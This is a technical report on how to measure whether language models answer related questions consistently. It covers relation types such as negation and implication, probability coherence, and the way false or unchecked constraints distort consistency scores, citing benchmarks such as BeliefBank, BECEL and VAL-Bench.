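# Measuring Belief Consistency in Language Models

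## What a consistency test measures

In a consistency test, a researcher asks a language model several related questions and checks whether its answers can all be true together. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is a swallow a bird?" and "Is a swallow a fish?" A researcher who has never heard of swallows can still tell that at least one answer is wrong, because nothing is both a bird and a fish. Researchers use these tests to find errors without an answer key and to learn whether one answer from a model is a fair guide to how it would answer if asked differently.

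### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the software usually draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

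A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most probable token even more likely. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. The software can also always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), but the text then tends to be generic and repetitive.

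A model can therefore answer the same question differently on different occasions. If it assigns probability 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no", it will answer "no" about three times in ten, even though the model has not changed. A tester who asks each question only once can mistake this sampling noise for a real conflict between the answers to two different questions.

### Belief, consistency, coherence and accuracy

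In this report, a model's beliefs are whatever its answers treat as true, whether or not the model has a mind. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition, in which a system appears to believe a statement if its answers fit that statement and its other beliefs. A system that believes eagles are birds should still agree when someone rewords the question, and should accept that eagles lay eggs and have feathers. Belief in this sense requires some consistency, because if a model answers yes to one wording and no to another, a tester has no definite belief to record.

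Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, while accuracy is the share of its answers that are true. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines a prediction as incorrect if it disagrees with what people know to be true, and predictions as inconsistent if they break a known rule.

A set of answers that are all true is consistent, so a conflict proves that at least one answer is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of question, like naming the same city as everyone's birthplace. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

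Coherence means that the probabilities a model gives are consistent with the rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts the probability that the evidence supports a claim at 0.7, and the probability that it does not at 0.6. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. A gambler who could trade at those prices would sell a one-dollar bet on each statement, collect $1.30, pay out $1 whichever turned out true, and keep 30 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the size of the largest one.

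Neither coherence nor consistency guarantees truth. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Coherence also differs from calibration, which means that the things a model rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration requires outcomes to compare with, and a system can be well calibrated on questions in one form but give conflicting probabilities when the same questions are asked in another.

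### The general form of a test

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the logic of these tests into one line. Take some inputs x₁, …, xₙ that stand in a relation P, which a person can verify. Work out the relation Q in which the true answers must then stand. Writing f(x) for the model's answer to x, the model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

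P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In their example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. Here P is that one event requires the other, and Q is that the required event must get at least as high a probability. A model that answered 50% and 40% would have made at least one bad forecast, "but we cannot know which one, a priori".

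The argument depends on P implying Q. If the rule has exceptions, the true answers may break it too, so a violation doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. Fluri and colleagues mainly used "hard" rules, which always hold. They accepted that they would miss some inconsistencies so that every one they reported would be a real mistake. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but for most properties it is hard to prove that a model is consistent over all inputs. A model that samples its answers can violate Q when it is asked the same question twice.

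Software engineers use the same method on other programs and call it metamorphic testing. They run a program several times on related inputs and check that the outputs relate to one another as they should.

### A small example

The swallow is a good specimen to work with, and it comes from Kassner and colleagues. Take four statements: a swallow is a bird, is a fish, has gills, has wings. Take four rules as well:

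- if X is a bird, X has wings;
- if X is a fish, X has gills;
- if X is a bird, X is not a fish;
- if X is a fish, X is not a bird.

Each rule is a constraint on which combinations of answers a model may give. A combination that breaks a constraint is a violation. The statements, labeled with the model's answers and linked by the constraints, form a belief graph.

If the model says yes to all four statements, it satisfies the wings rule and the gills rule but breaks the other two, because it has called the swallow both a bird and a fish. Those two rules are the same prohibition stated in opposite directions, so there is only one conflict, and withdrawing either the bird answer or the fish answer removes it.

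| Statement | Model's answers | "Bird" withdrawn | "Fish" withdrawn | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | yes | no | yes | yes |
| is a fish | yes | yes | no | no |
| has gills | yes | yes | yes | no |
| has wings | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Breaks a rule? | yes | no | no | no |
| Correct answers | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Withdrawing "bird" and withdrawing "fish" both satisfy every rule, and the rules don't favour either repair. Withdrawing "bird" makes the model consistent but less accurate than it was. Withdrawing "fish" is the better repair, but it leaves the claim that the bird has gills. The test can't detect that error until someone adds a rule connecting birds with gills.

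### Why measure it

A consistency test needs no answer key. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall within various ranges. They could score the coherence of the replies without knowing the actual return. Coherence also distinguished the models better than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 in accuracy.

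A related reason to test consistency is that sometimes nobody knows the right answers. Fluri and colleagues were concerned with models that outperform people, because people have difficulty judging such models' individual decisions. They tried the approach on chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments. In chess, for example, a person can check that a model gives a position and its mirror image the same value without knowing what that value should be.

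The third reason is that a correct answer may not show that a model understood what it was asked about. *Are Red Roses Red* (Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, 2019) describes a model that correctly counted one bird in a photograph. It then answered no when asked whether there was one bird, yes when asked whether there were two, and no when asked whether there were any. Anyone who marked only the first answer would have credited the model with seeing what was in the picture.

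The same problem arises when software acts on a model's output. Li, He and Li tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by reading the probability of its first answer token. The model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, so an automatic decision based on its answer would depend on whether someone had asked about the statement or its negation.

There is more reason to take an answer at face value when it comes from a stronger model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about medical screening, a hidden-role game and the results of social science experiments, framing each case in 16 different ways. They tried to summarise all the responses to a case with one number, a degree of belief, and used some of the responses to predict others. The predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable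 models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. Even so, Smolin and Wilder treat any single output as a noisy reading of the belief, which is a reason to collect more than one.

### A short history

Early tests of this kind examined models for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, generated sentences on which such models broke logical rules, for instance that if one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first. They noted that an inconsistent result reveals an error even to someone who does not know the true relations. A year later, Li, Gupta and colleagues tested a model that scored about 90% on a standard NLI test. They selected sentence triples where the model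 classified the first as entailing the second and the second as contradicting the third. In about 46% of these, the model failed to classify the first as contradicting the third. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the idea to question answering. They asked models follow-up questions whose answers followed from the models' earlier correct answers, and no model averaged above 75%. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested paraphrases of 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns, and the most consistent model gave matching answers to 61% of pairs. The same year, Kassner and colleagues extended testing from pairs of answers to whole belief graphs.

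Those systems are out of date, and some of the old failures have nearly gone. Li, He and Li cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. Work on frontier models in 2026 has found subtler failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models easy tasks in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four tries at all four variants. That test needs an answer key, so it measures reliable correctness rather than consistency alone. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) compared consistency with correctness directly on finance questions and found that 60% of the wrong answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were highly consistent.

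### The choices a tester makes

A consistency score depends on the test as well as on the model. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. The main decisions come in roughly this order:

1. Which relation types to test. A relation type is the kind of link between questions that the test relies on, such as paraphrase, negation or implication.
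2. How to check that the constraints hold. "Birds have wings" is safer than "birds fly", which penguins break.
3. Which readout to use, meaning the procedure that turns a model's output or internal state into a recorded answer. When Li, He and Li had Qwen3.8-27B state its probabilities in words instead of taking them from the first token, its average violation of the negation rule fell from 0.293 to 0.122.
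4. How to decide whether two free-text answers agree. Testers can hand this to an NLI model or to a model judge, a second language model that compares the answers.
5. What to do with an abstention, a reply that declines to commit to an answer. "It depends which swallow you mean" contradicts nothing, and a model that always replied that way would never break a rule.
6. How many times to repeat and reword each question. Persistent inconsistency is the conflict that remains after averaging over the repeats and rewordings, once sampling noise has mostly cancelled out.
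7. How to score a whole belief graph, including whether the swallow's one conflict counts once or twice.
8. Whether to draw questions at random, which estimates how often a model slips, or to hunt for the worst cases.
9. Whether to collect true answers for at least some of the questions, so as to set consistency beside accuracy.
10. What to compare the score with. People contradict themselves too, and their test-retest reliability (how closely a respondent's answers match when the same questions come round on a second occasion) gives a more realistic yardstick than perfection.

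## Choosing which relations to test

The swallow test used two types of relation between statements: implication (if it is a bird, it has wings) and mutual exclusion (it cannot be both a bird and a fish). Researchers can choose from about ten such types. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so the meaning of a consistency score depends largely on which types the test includes.

### The relation types

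In the table, P(A) is the probability that a model gives to A.

| Relation type | Rule | Example | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, same answer | "Is a swallow a bird?" and "Do swallows belong to the birds?" | The answer depends on the wording |
| Negation | Yes to exactly one | "Is a swallow a bird?" and "Is it true that a swallow is not a bird?" | The model misreads "not", or leans towards yes or no |
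| Implication | Yes to the first requires yes to the second | "Is a swallow a bird?" and "Does a swallow have wings?" | The model misses a consequence of its own answer |
| Mutual exclusion | Never yes to both | "Is a swallow a bird?" and "Is a swallow a fish?" | The model accepts incompatible descriptions |
| Symmetry | Swapping the two things compared changes nothing | "Does A contradict B?" and "Does B contradict A?" | The answer depends on the order |
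| Transitivity | Two links require a third | "Is a swallow a bird?", "Is every bird an animal?" and "Is a swallow an animal?" | The model has both facts but does not combine them |
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Rain tomorrow; no rain tomorrow | The probability depends on which side the question names |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) ≤ P(A) | Rain and wind tomorrow; rain tomorrow | Added detail makes an event look likelier |
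| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | A cancelled match, with and without rain | The overall forecast does not fit the cases behind it |
| Producing and judging | The model accepts an answer that it gave | "Name a noble gas" (helium) and "Is helium a noble gas?" | The model gives answers that it rejects on review |

Negation takes more care than the table suggests, because its effect depends on which part of the question is negated. In "Who wrote the book that won the prize?", negating "won" changes which book the question is about, while negating "wrote" changes what counts as an answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) first finds the part of a question that asks for the answer, negates only that, and leaves out questions where the scope of the negation is ambiguous. It also writes each negation in four forms. *Benchmarking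 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) shows that form matters, reporting very different accuracy on identical content depending on whether the negation is a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not". Nested negations were the hardest category in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), where GPT-5.4 was consistent on 50% of them, against 84% in the next hardest category.

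A mutual exclusion test can require a model to accept at most one of two incompatible descriptions, or exactly one. The first rule holds for any incompatible pair. The second holds only when one of the descriptions is true, so it works for a swallow with "bird" and "fish" but not with "mammal" and "reptile", both of which a model should reject.

The same relation applies to opinions. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 114,745 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia sections on controversies. In one pair, the model is asked to explain why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers in one prompt, and why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development in the other. A model judge rates each pair of replies from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the score is the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Two neutral replies or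 two refusals count as consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. The January 2026 revision reports a range of about 10% to 80% across models, with only Claude models near the top. However, each prompt attributes a belief to the model, so a low score may reflect that the model is willing to argue any case on request as much as that its views are unstable.

Only some relations are symmetric. Contradiction is, but entailment generally isn't, since "it is a dog" entails "it is an animal" and not the reverse. If a relation has a direction, a tester can check its converse. For example, if breakfast came before the meeting, the meeting came after breakfast. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests converses using Allen's interval algebra, which lists the ways two time intervals can be related. The algebra also allows a form of transitivity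 test, because the answers for two pairs of events often determine the answer for a third. Violation rates differed between models by two orders of magnitude.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to rain, 0.5 to a match being cancelled if it rains, and 0.1 to the match being cancelled if it does not. By the total-probability rule, its overall probability of cancellation should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. This check uses four separate answers, so it is more exposed to sampling noise than a check that uses two.

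The rule about producing and judging runs in one direction only. A model that answers "helium" should accept helium, but a model that almost never answers "oganesson" has not thereby rejected it. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for the same event, yet nobody would expect a model to produce them equally often. They correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. Write p₊ for the probability that it produces an answer when asked for a correct one, p₋ for the probability that it produces the same answer when asked for an incorrect one, and v for the probability that it accepts the answer on review. For an idealized rational agent,

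v / (1 − v) = (p₊ / p₋) × r,

where r compares how readily the agent uses the expression in the two situations. If a rare word is equally rare in both, r is about 1. A model that produced "oganesson" with probability 0.002 when asked for a noble gas, and 0.00002 when asked for something that is not one, should accept it at odds of 100 to 1. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that the correction is approximate, since developers seldom train models to give wrong answers on request.

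### The BECEL typology and later tests

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, sorted the relations that researchers had been testing under different names. They described each kind of consistency by a belief, which is what the model considers true, and a principle, which determines what other answers fit that belief. This gave them three families:

- Semantic consistency means giving the same answer to texts with the same meaning. It applies to every task.
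- Logical consistency means avoiding contradiction, and it divides into negational, symmetric, transitive and additive consistency. The additive kind was their own addition: if a model assigns two texts to the same category, it should assign the two joined together to that category as well.
- Factual consistency means agreeing with known facts or with a given text. This is close to accuracy, and they left it out of their benchmark because other tests already covered it.

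A logical relation can be tested only on tasks where it applies. If a model sorts news by subject, for example, negating a report should not change the model's answer, because reports that the footballer Son Heung-min has or has not signed a new contract both belong under sport. Jang and colleagues therefore matched relations to tasks one by one, which gave them 19 combinations with between 140 and about 53,000 items each.

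Their categories don't cover the probability identities or producing and judging. Other researchers were testing both by 2024, and work from 2025 and 2026 has developed these tests further. Newer tests have also applied the old relations to new material, such as contested opinions, personality questionnaires and the order of events in a story. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) wrote each relation as a logical formula. Their method takes a model's probabilities for the individual statements and calculates how much probability falls on combinations that satisfy the formula. A tester can then use one scale to score any relation that logic can express, instead of inventing a new measure for each.

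### What makes a constraint informative

A model can satisfy some constraints easily by chance. Richardson and colleagues measure how informative a constraint is as −log₂ s₀ bits, where s₀ is the share of yes/no combinations that the constraint allows. This share is also the probability that a model would satisfy the constraint if it answered each question by tossing a fair coin.

| Constraint | Combinations allowed | Informativeness |
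|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 7 of 8 | 0.193 bits |
| Implication | 3 of 4 | 0.415 bits |
| Mutual exclusion ("not both") | 3 of 4 | 0.415 bits |
| Mutual exclusion ("exactly one") | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |
| Negation | 2 of 4 | 1 bit |

Raw satisfaction rates are therefore not comparable across types. If a model satisfies a constraint at rate s, and coin tossing would satisfy it at rate s₀, the corrected score is (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀), which is 0 for coin tossing and 1 for perfect satisfaction. A rate of 90% becomes 0.8 for negation but only 0.2 for transitivity. A constraint with more bits is not always better, because a model may fail a very demanding constraint, while a weaker one can show which part of the knowledge the model has.

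An implication also tests a model's consistency only if the model accepts the premise. A model that answers no to every question never violates "if it is a bird, it has wings", because it never answers yes to "is it a bird?" Jang and colleagues therefore scored transitive and additive items only where the model had answered both premises correctly. A tester without an answer key can instead keep the items whose premises the model accepts, and should report how many items remain.

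The conclusion also has to be in some doubt. "If a swallow is a bird, a swallow is a living thing" is a poor item because the model would probably answer yes to "is a living thing" for any animal. A simple check is to test the conclusion on things that don't fit the premise. "Has feathers" passes because a model with basic knowledge of animals will answer no for a trout.

Testing probabilities on well-known facts can make a model look more coherent than it is. Models tend to give such facts probabilities near 0 or 1, and a model that gives 0.99 to a statement and 0.02 to its negation misses the complement rule by only 0.01. Li, He and Li found this pattern in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. Its average violation of the complement rule was 0.142 where its answer was near 0.5 and 0.018 where its answer was near 0 or 1. To compare Jev fairly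 with Qwen3.8-27B, they looked separately at 253 pairs where the two systems had given similar probabilities to the original statement. The gap between the systems' violations was as large as before.

Coherent answers can still be uninformative. In that study, exactly one of three labels applied to each item, so a system that assigned a probability of 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negated label would pass all the checks.

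### Where constraints come from

A few rules written by hand can cover many items. Li, He and Li applied a short list of identities to 160 items, asking ten questions about each. The identities follow from the wording of the questions, so they don't depend on facts about the subject. The drawback is that a list written by hand includes only the relations its writers thought of. Li, He and Li's list has no conjunction or total-probability check.

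Knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts stored as links between entities, can supply many rules. Richardson and colleagues used them to generate between about 500 and 1,000 examples for each of five relation types, had a language model filter out bad ones, and checked a random sample of 50 themselves. Knowledge graphs cover categories and places well (a golden retriever is a dog, Paris is in France) but contain little about opinions or forecasts.

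Templates give more control over form. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* uses 350 families of generated questions, all checked and corrected by hand. A failure then points to a particular logical form, but the questions are less varied than the ones people ask.

A language model can write constraints about almost anything, including topics that no database covers. In *VAL-Bench*, the open model Gemma 3 27B judged how prominent each issue was and then wrote both prompts. The resulting set reflects Wikipedia's coverage and Gemma's judgment. A quarter of the issues are political, and about 95% fall in the third or fourth of five levels of prominence. Constraints written by a model also need the most checking, because the false ones can be just as fluent as the true ones.

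### How the choice changes the score

BECEL shows how much the choice of relations matters. The figures below are the percentages of inconsistent answers from one model, RoBERTa-large, which is now obsolete.

| Task | Paraphrase | Negation | Symmetry | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two sentences mean the same | 8.4 | 84.2 | 4.3 | – |
| Natural language inference (SNLI dataset) | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 3.5 |
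| Deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 9.3 | – | 7.3 | 46.6 |

Testing only paraphrases would have made the model look fairly consistent on all three tasks, while testing negation would have given a figure of 84% or 6%, depending on the task. Jang and colleagues suspected that the low figure was an artifact of the training data. About 68% of SNLI training examples with a negated second sentence were labeled "contradiction", so a model could pass by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction.

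Two tests of the same relation type can also give conflicting results. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, changed inputs without changing their meaning, either by swapping the order of two labelled sentences or by replacing the colon after each label with brackets. On one inference task, RoBERTa-large kept its answer 64% of the time after the swap and 99% of the time after the punctuation change. On a different task, T5-base kept its answer 87% of the time after the swap and 0.1% of the time after the punctuation change.

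Consistency also varies with the subject matter and with how closely the questions are logically linked. Jev's average violation of the complement rule was 0.080 on questions about how two sentences relate and 0.036 on questions about medical abstracts. In *VAL-Bench*, models were more consistent on prominent issues than on obscure ones, and this held even for models that almost never refused to answer. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when the events they asked about had richer logical relationships.

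These differences are more troublesome because the ranking of models often changes with the relation type. Richardson and colleagues tested 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest, came first on transitivity and last on mutual exclusion between categories. Llama-3.1-8B came last on transitivity and second on negation. Within each of the three model families, larger models generally scored lower on implication.

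That last result doesn't show that larger models reason worse. The researchers inferred each model's beliefs from how likely it was to continue a sentence with a given word, and after "A golden retriever is a" the word "dog" is a more natural continuation than "mammal". They adjusted the probabilities for competing words, but this may not remove the whole effect. All 12 models were also base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

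Personality questionnaires show a similar split between relation types. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and earlier on 38 pairs of similar items, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs of opposed items, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models did well on the similar pairs and poorly on the opposed ones. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted any answer above 2.5 on a 1-to-5 scale as high. A model that always chose the neutral 3 would pass every similar pair and fail every opposed one. Even so, the result shows why a test with only paraphrases is too lenient, since a model can pass it by giving the same answer to every item.

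Li, He and Li examine most closely whether different probability identities agree. The figures are average violations, so lower is better. Those for Qwen3.8-27B come from the probability of its first answer token.

| Identity | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(X) + P(Y or Z) = 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| P(Y or Z) = P(Y) + P(Z) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
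| P(not X) = P(Y or Z) | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Yes/no question and multiple-choice question give the same P(X) | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Jev does better on every line, but its lead ranges from more than sixfold to almost nothing. When the researchers rescaled the yes/no probabilities to add up to 1, the other system led on the last line, though the difference was within the margin of error. The two systems also failed on different items, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the sizes of their complement violations.

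The identities are not independent measurements either. Jev gave single labels about 0.047 too much probability on average. This bias accounts for most of its skew in the complement test. It also accounts for the whole average excess of 0.141 in the three-label sum, which includes the bias three times. Averaging the rows of such a table into one score would count the same bias several times.

### Drawing up a constraint set

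No standard recipe exists, but the evidence above supports a procedure like this one.

1. Write down the decision that the score will inform, and list the ways in which related questions will actually reach the model. An automatic filter that acts on probabilities needs the complement rule and a comparison of question formats. A chatbot needs paraphrase and negation.
2. Choose the relation types that match the list. Include at least one that a model cannot pass by always agreeing and one that it cannot pass by always refusing to agree. Negation does both jobs.
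3. Draw topics in proportion to expected use, with some obscure ones, and limit the number of questions about any one entity. Ten pairs about swallows say less than ten pairs about ten animals.
4. Pick a source for each type. A knowledge graph suits facts about categories, while opinions need prompts from a person or a model. Check that the constraints hold before using them.
5. Run a small pilot. Drop items whose conclusions the model accepts regardless of the premise, and record how often it accepts the premises.
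6. Set the number of items from the precision required. For a violation rate, 400 independent pairs give a 95% margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points, and 100 pairs give about 10. Comparing two models to the same precision takes roughly twice as many pairs if each model gets its own set, and usually fewer if both get the same set.
7. Report each relation type separately, with its number of usable items.

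Strong models need larger test sets because their violations may be rare. If a model passes all of n independent pairs, its true violation rate could be as high as about 3/n, so passing 300 pairs only rules out rates above about 1%.

As an example, take a museum that wants to know whether a model will give visitors steady answers about animals. A reasonable first set might look like this:

| Relation type | Pairs to write | Reason |
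|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 400 | Visitors word the same question differently |
| Negation | 400 | Some visitors will ask leading questions |
| Implication | 600 | If the model accepts two premises in three, 400 remain usable |
| Mutual exclusion ("exactly one") | 400 | Confusing one kind of animal with another is a likely mistake |
| Producing and judging | 400 | Visitors will ask "Are you sure?" |
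| Symmetry and probability identities | 0 | Few visitors will ask for comparisons or odds |

If the museum is limited to 500 pairs, it should test only paraphrase and negation, with about 250 pairs each. Spreading them over five types would give each score a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to separate most models.

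## Checking that the constraints hold

A violation counts against the model only if the constraint is true, so a tester has to check the constraints before trusting the score. Suppose the museum's test includes the rule "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and a visitor asks about a boxer whose tail a vet removed. A model that calls the boxer a dog and says it has no tail breaks the rule, although both answers are correct.

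### How constraints fail

| Type of error | Constraint | Why true answers can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase that shifts the meaning | "Do swallows migrate?" and "Do all swallows migrate?" get the same answer | Some swallow species stay put all year |
| Several right answers | Two wordings of "Name a country that borders Greece" get the same answer | Albania and Bulgaria are both right |
| General rule with exceptions | If X is a dog, X has a tail | Some dogs have none |
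| Ambiguous word | "A bat is an animal" and "A bat is sports equipment" are never both true | Each is true in one sense of "bat" |
| False presupposition | Einstein won his second Nobel Prize either before 1930 or later | He won only one |
| Inexact opposite | Exactly one of "The price will rise" and "The price will fall" is true | The price may stay the same |

Some of these errors are easy to miss in a long list of fluent sentences. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, had three models reword its questions. One question concerned experiments in which an oscillation died out within 269.3 seconds. The smallest model, Qwen3 4B, turned it into a question about oscillations that had not died out by then. The other two kept the condition.

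A question can also have several right answers without appearing to. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used logic puzzles with program-generated clues and found that 106 of the 189 puzzles had more than one valid solution. A model that gave two different valid solutions to such a puzzle would seem to contradict itself.

Inexact opposites are the easiest to repair, because a tester can usually build the opposite from the original sentence. Fluri and colleagues asked for the probability that "any person" preserved by freezing would be revived by a certain date, and then that "no person" would. Exactly one of those must happen. The personality items "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say" are not exact opposites, since someone may do a little of both. Forecasting questions come with rules for deciding the outcome, and two questions with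 opposite titles can both have the answer "yes" if those rules differ. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) therefore used a second model call to compare the rules, and discarded pairs in which one question did not negate the other.

A question with a false presupposition has no right answer, so the main problem is how to score a model that declines to answer it.

### How BeliefBank got its rules

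BeliefBank, the source of the swallow example, shows how errors get in even when people check the rules. Kassner and colleagues started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. They chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", that appear in it more than 100 times, and left out clearly ambiguous words such as "bat". They collected the facts that used one of six relations (is a, has a, made of, part of, has the property, is capable of), turned them into rules with simple templates, and removed the factually wrong ones by hand, which left 1,836 implications.

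For mutual exclusion, Kassner and colleagues used the category trees in ConceptNet and in WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns under broader nouns. They assumed that two categories directly under the same parent exclude each other, which gave 388 pairs. Each pair makes two rules, one in each direction, so the total is 1,836 + 2 × 388 = 2,612. They call the assumption an approximation, and it can fail. For example, WordNet lists "poodle" and "puppy" directly under "dog", but a young poodle is both.

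The implications have exceptions too. "Dogs have tails" is what linguists call a generic, a sentence people accept as true despite knowing of counterexamples. It will pass a check for factual correctness even though it is false as a rule about every dog.

The same rules also supplied most of the labels used to score accuracy. For each of 85 animals and plants, Kassner and colleagues labeled by hand only the statements that no other statement implied, and used the rules to infer the rest. They call the resulting 12,525 labels "silver" because the rules don't hold for everything. If the rules wrongly imply that penguins fly, a model that denies it loses a mark for both consistency and accuracy. The two scores can then seem to confirm each other even though both errors come from the same faulty rule.

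Kassner and colleagues allowed for exceptions by giving each rule a weight, the penalty for breaking it, but they tuned only two weights. One covered all the implications and exclusions, so "dogs have tails" weighed as much as "a bird is not a fish". The other covered an extra group of reverse rules ("if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ..."), which they added to stop a model from passing by denying everything. A program used the weights to repair the model's answers, but the consistency score counted every broken rule equally.

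### What a few false constraints do to a score

Let e be the share of constraints that are false, b the share of those that the model breaks, and v the share of valid constraints that it breaks. The measured violation rate is

e × b + (1 − e) × v.

Suppose that 5% of the constraints are false and that a well-informed model breaks all of them, along with 2% of the valid ones. The measured violation rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, or 6.9%, which is more than three times the model's 2% rate on valid constraints. About 72% of the measured violations (0.05 / 0.069) come from the false constraints.

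A worse model can even have a lower measured violation rate. For example, a model might break 4% of the valid constraints, twice as many as the better model, but only half of the false ones, because it believes that all dogs have tails. Its measured rate would be 0.025 + 0.038 = 0.063, or 6.3%, compared with 6.9% for the better model.

The next table keeps the well-informed model and varies the share of false constraints.

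| False constraints | Measured rate | Violations that are the test's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 34% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 51% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 72% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 85% |

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this effect in practice. The researchers measured how often a model's answer to a question differed from its most common answer across several rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings and judged whether each kept the meaning, with an NLI model as a second check. On grade-school math problems, people agreed with this filter 92.4% of the time. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each rewording, agreement rose to about 97.7%, and the mismatch rates changed as follows.

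| Model | Original filter | With GPT-5 as an extra judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.12% | 2.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under stricter filtering. That is fair for the weaker models, but the rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell by half. Part of that drop may be because the extra judge also cut the average number of rewordings per question from 8.44 to 7.30. All five models are old. Current models make fewer real mistakes on problems like these, so bad rewordings would probably account for an even larger share of their apparent inconsistency.

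### What audits have found

Researchers have audited ParaRel, the set of fill-in-the-blank patterns behind the 2021 paraphrase results, at least twice. Elazar and colleagues, who made it, did the first audit. They had aimed for "quasi-paraphrases", which mean the same for practical purposes without being strictly equivalent, such as "premiered on" and "originally aired on" for a television series. They asked graduate students in language processing to judge 156 of them, and the students agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases. They then reviewed the disagreements and fixed many of the remaining problems.

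They had also excluded relations with several right answers, such as which countries share a border, but some remained. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found that 647 of the 23,097 entries had the same subject and relation as another entry. For example, one entry names Sony as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console, and another names Nintendo. The worst relation was "official language", with 280 duplicates in 900 entries, and they dropped it. The students could not have caught these duplicates, because they judged only whether the patterns meant the same thing.

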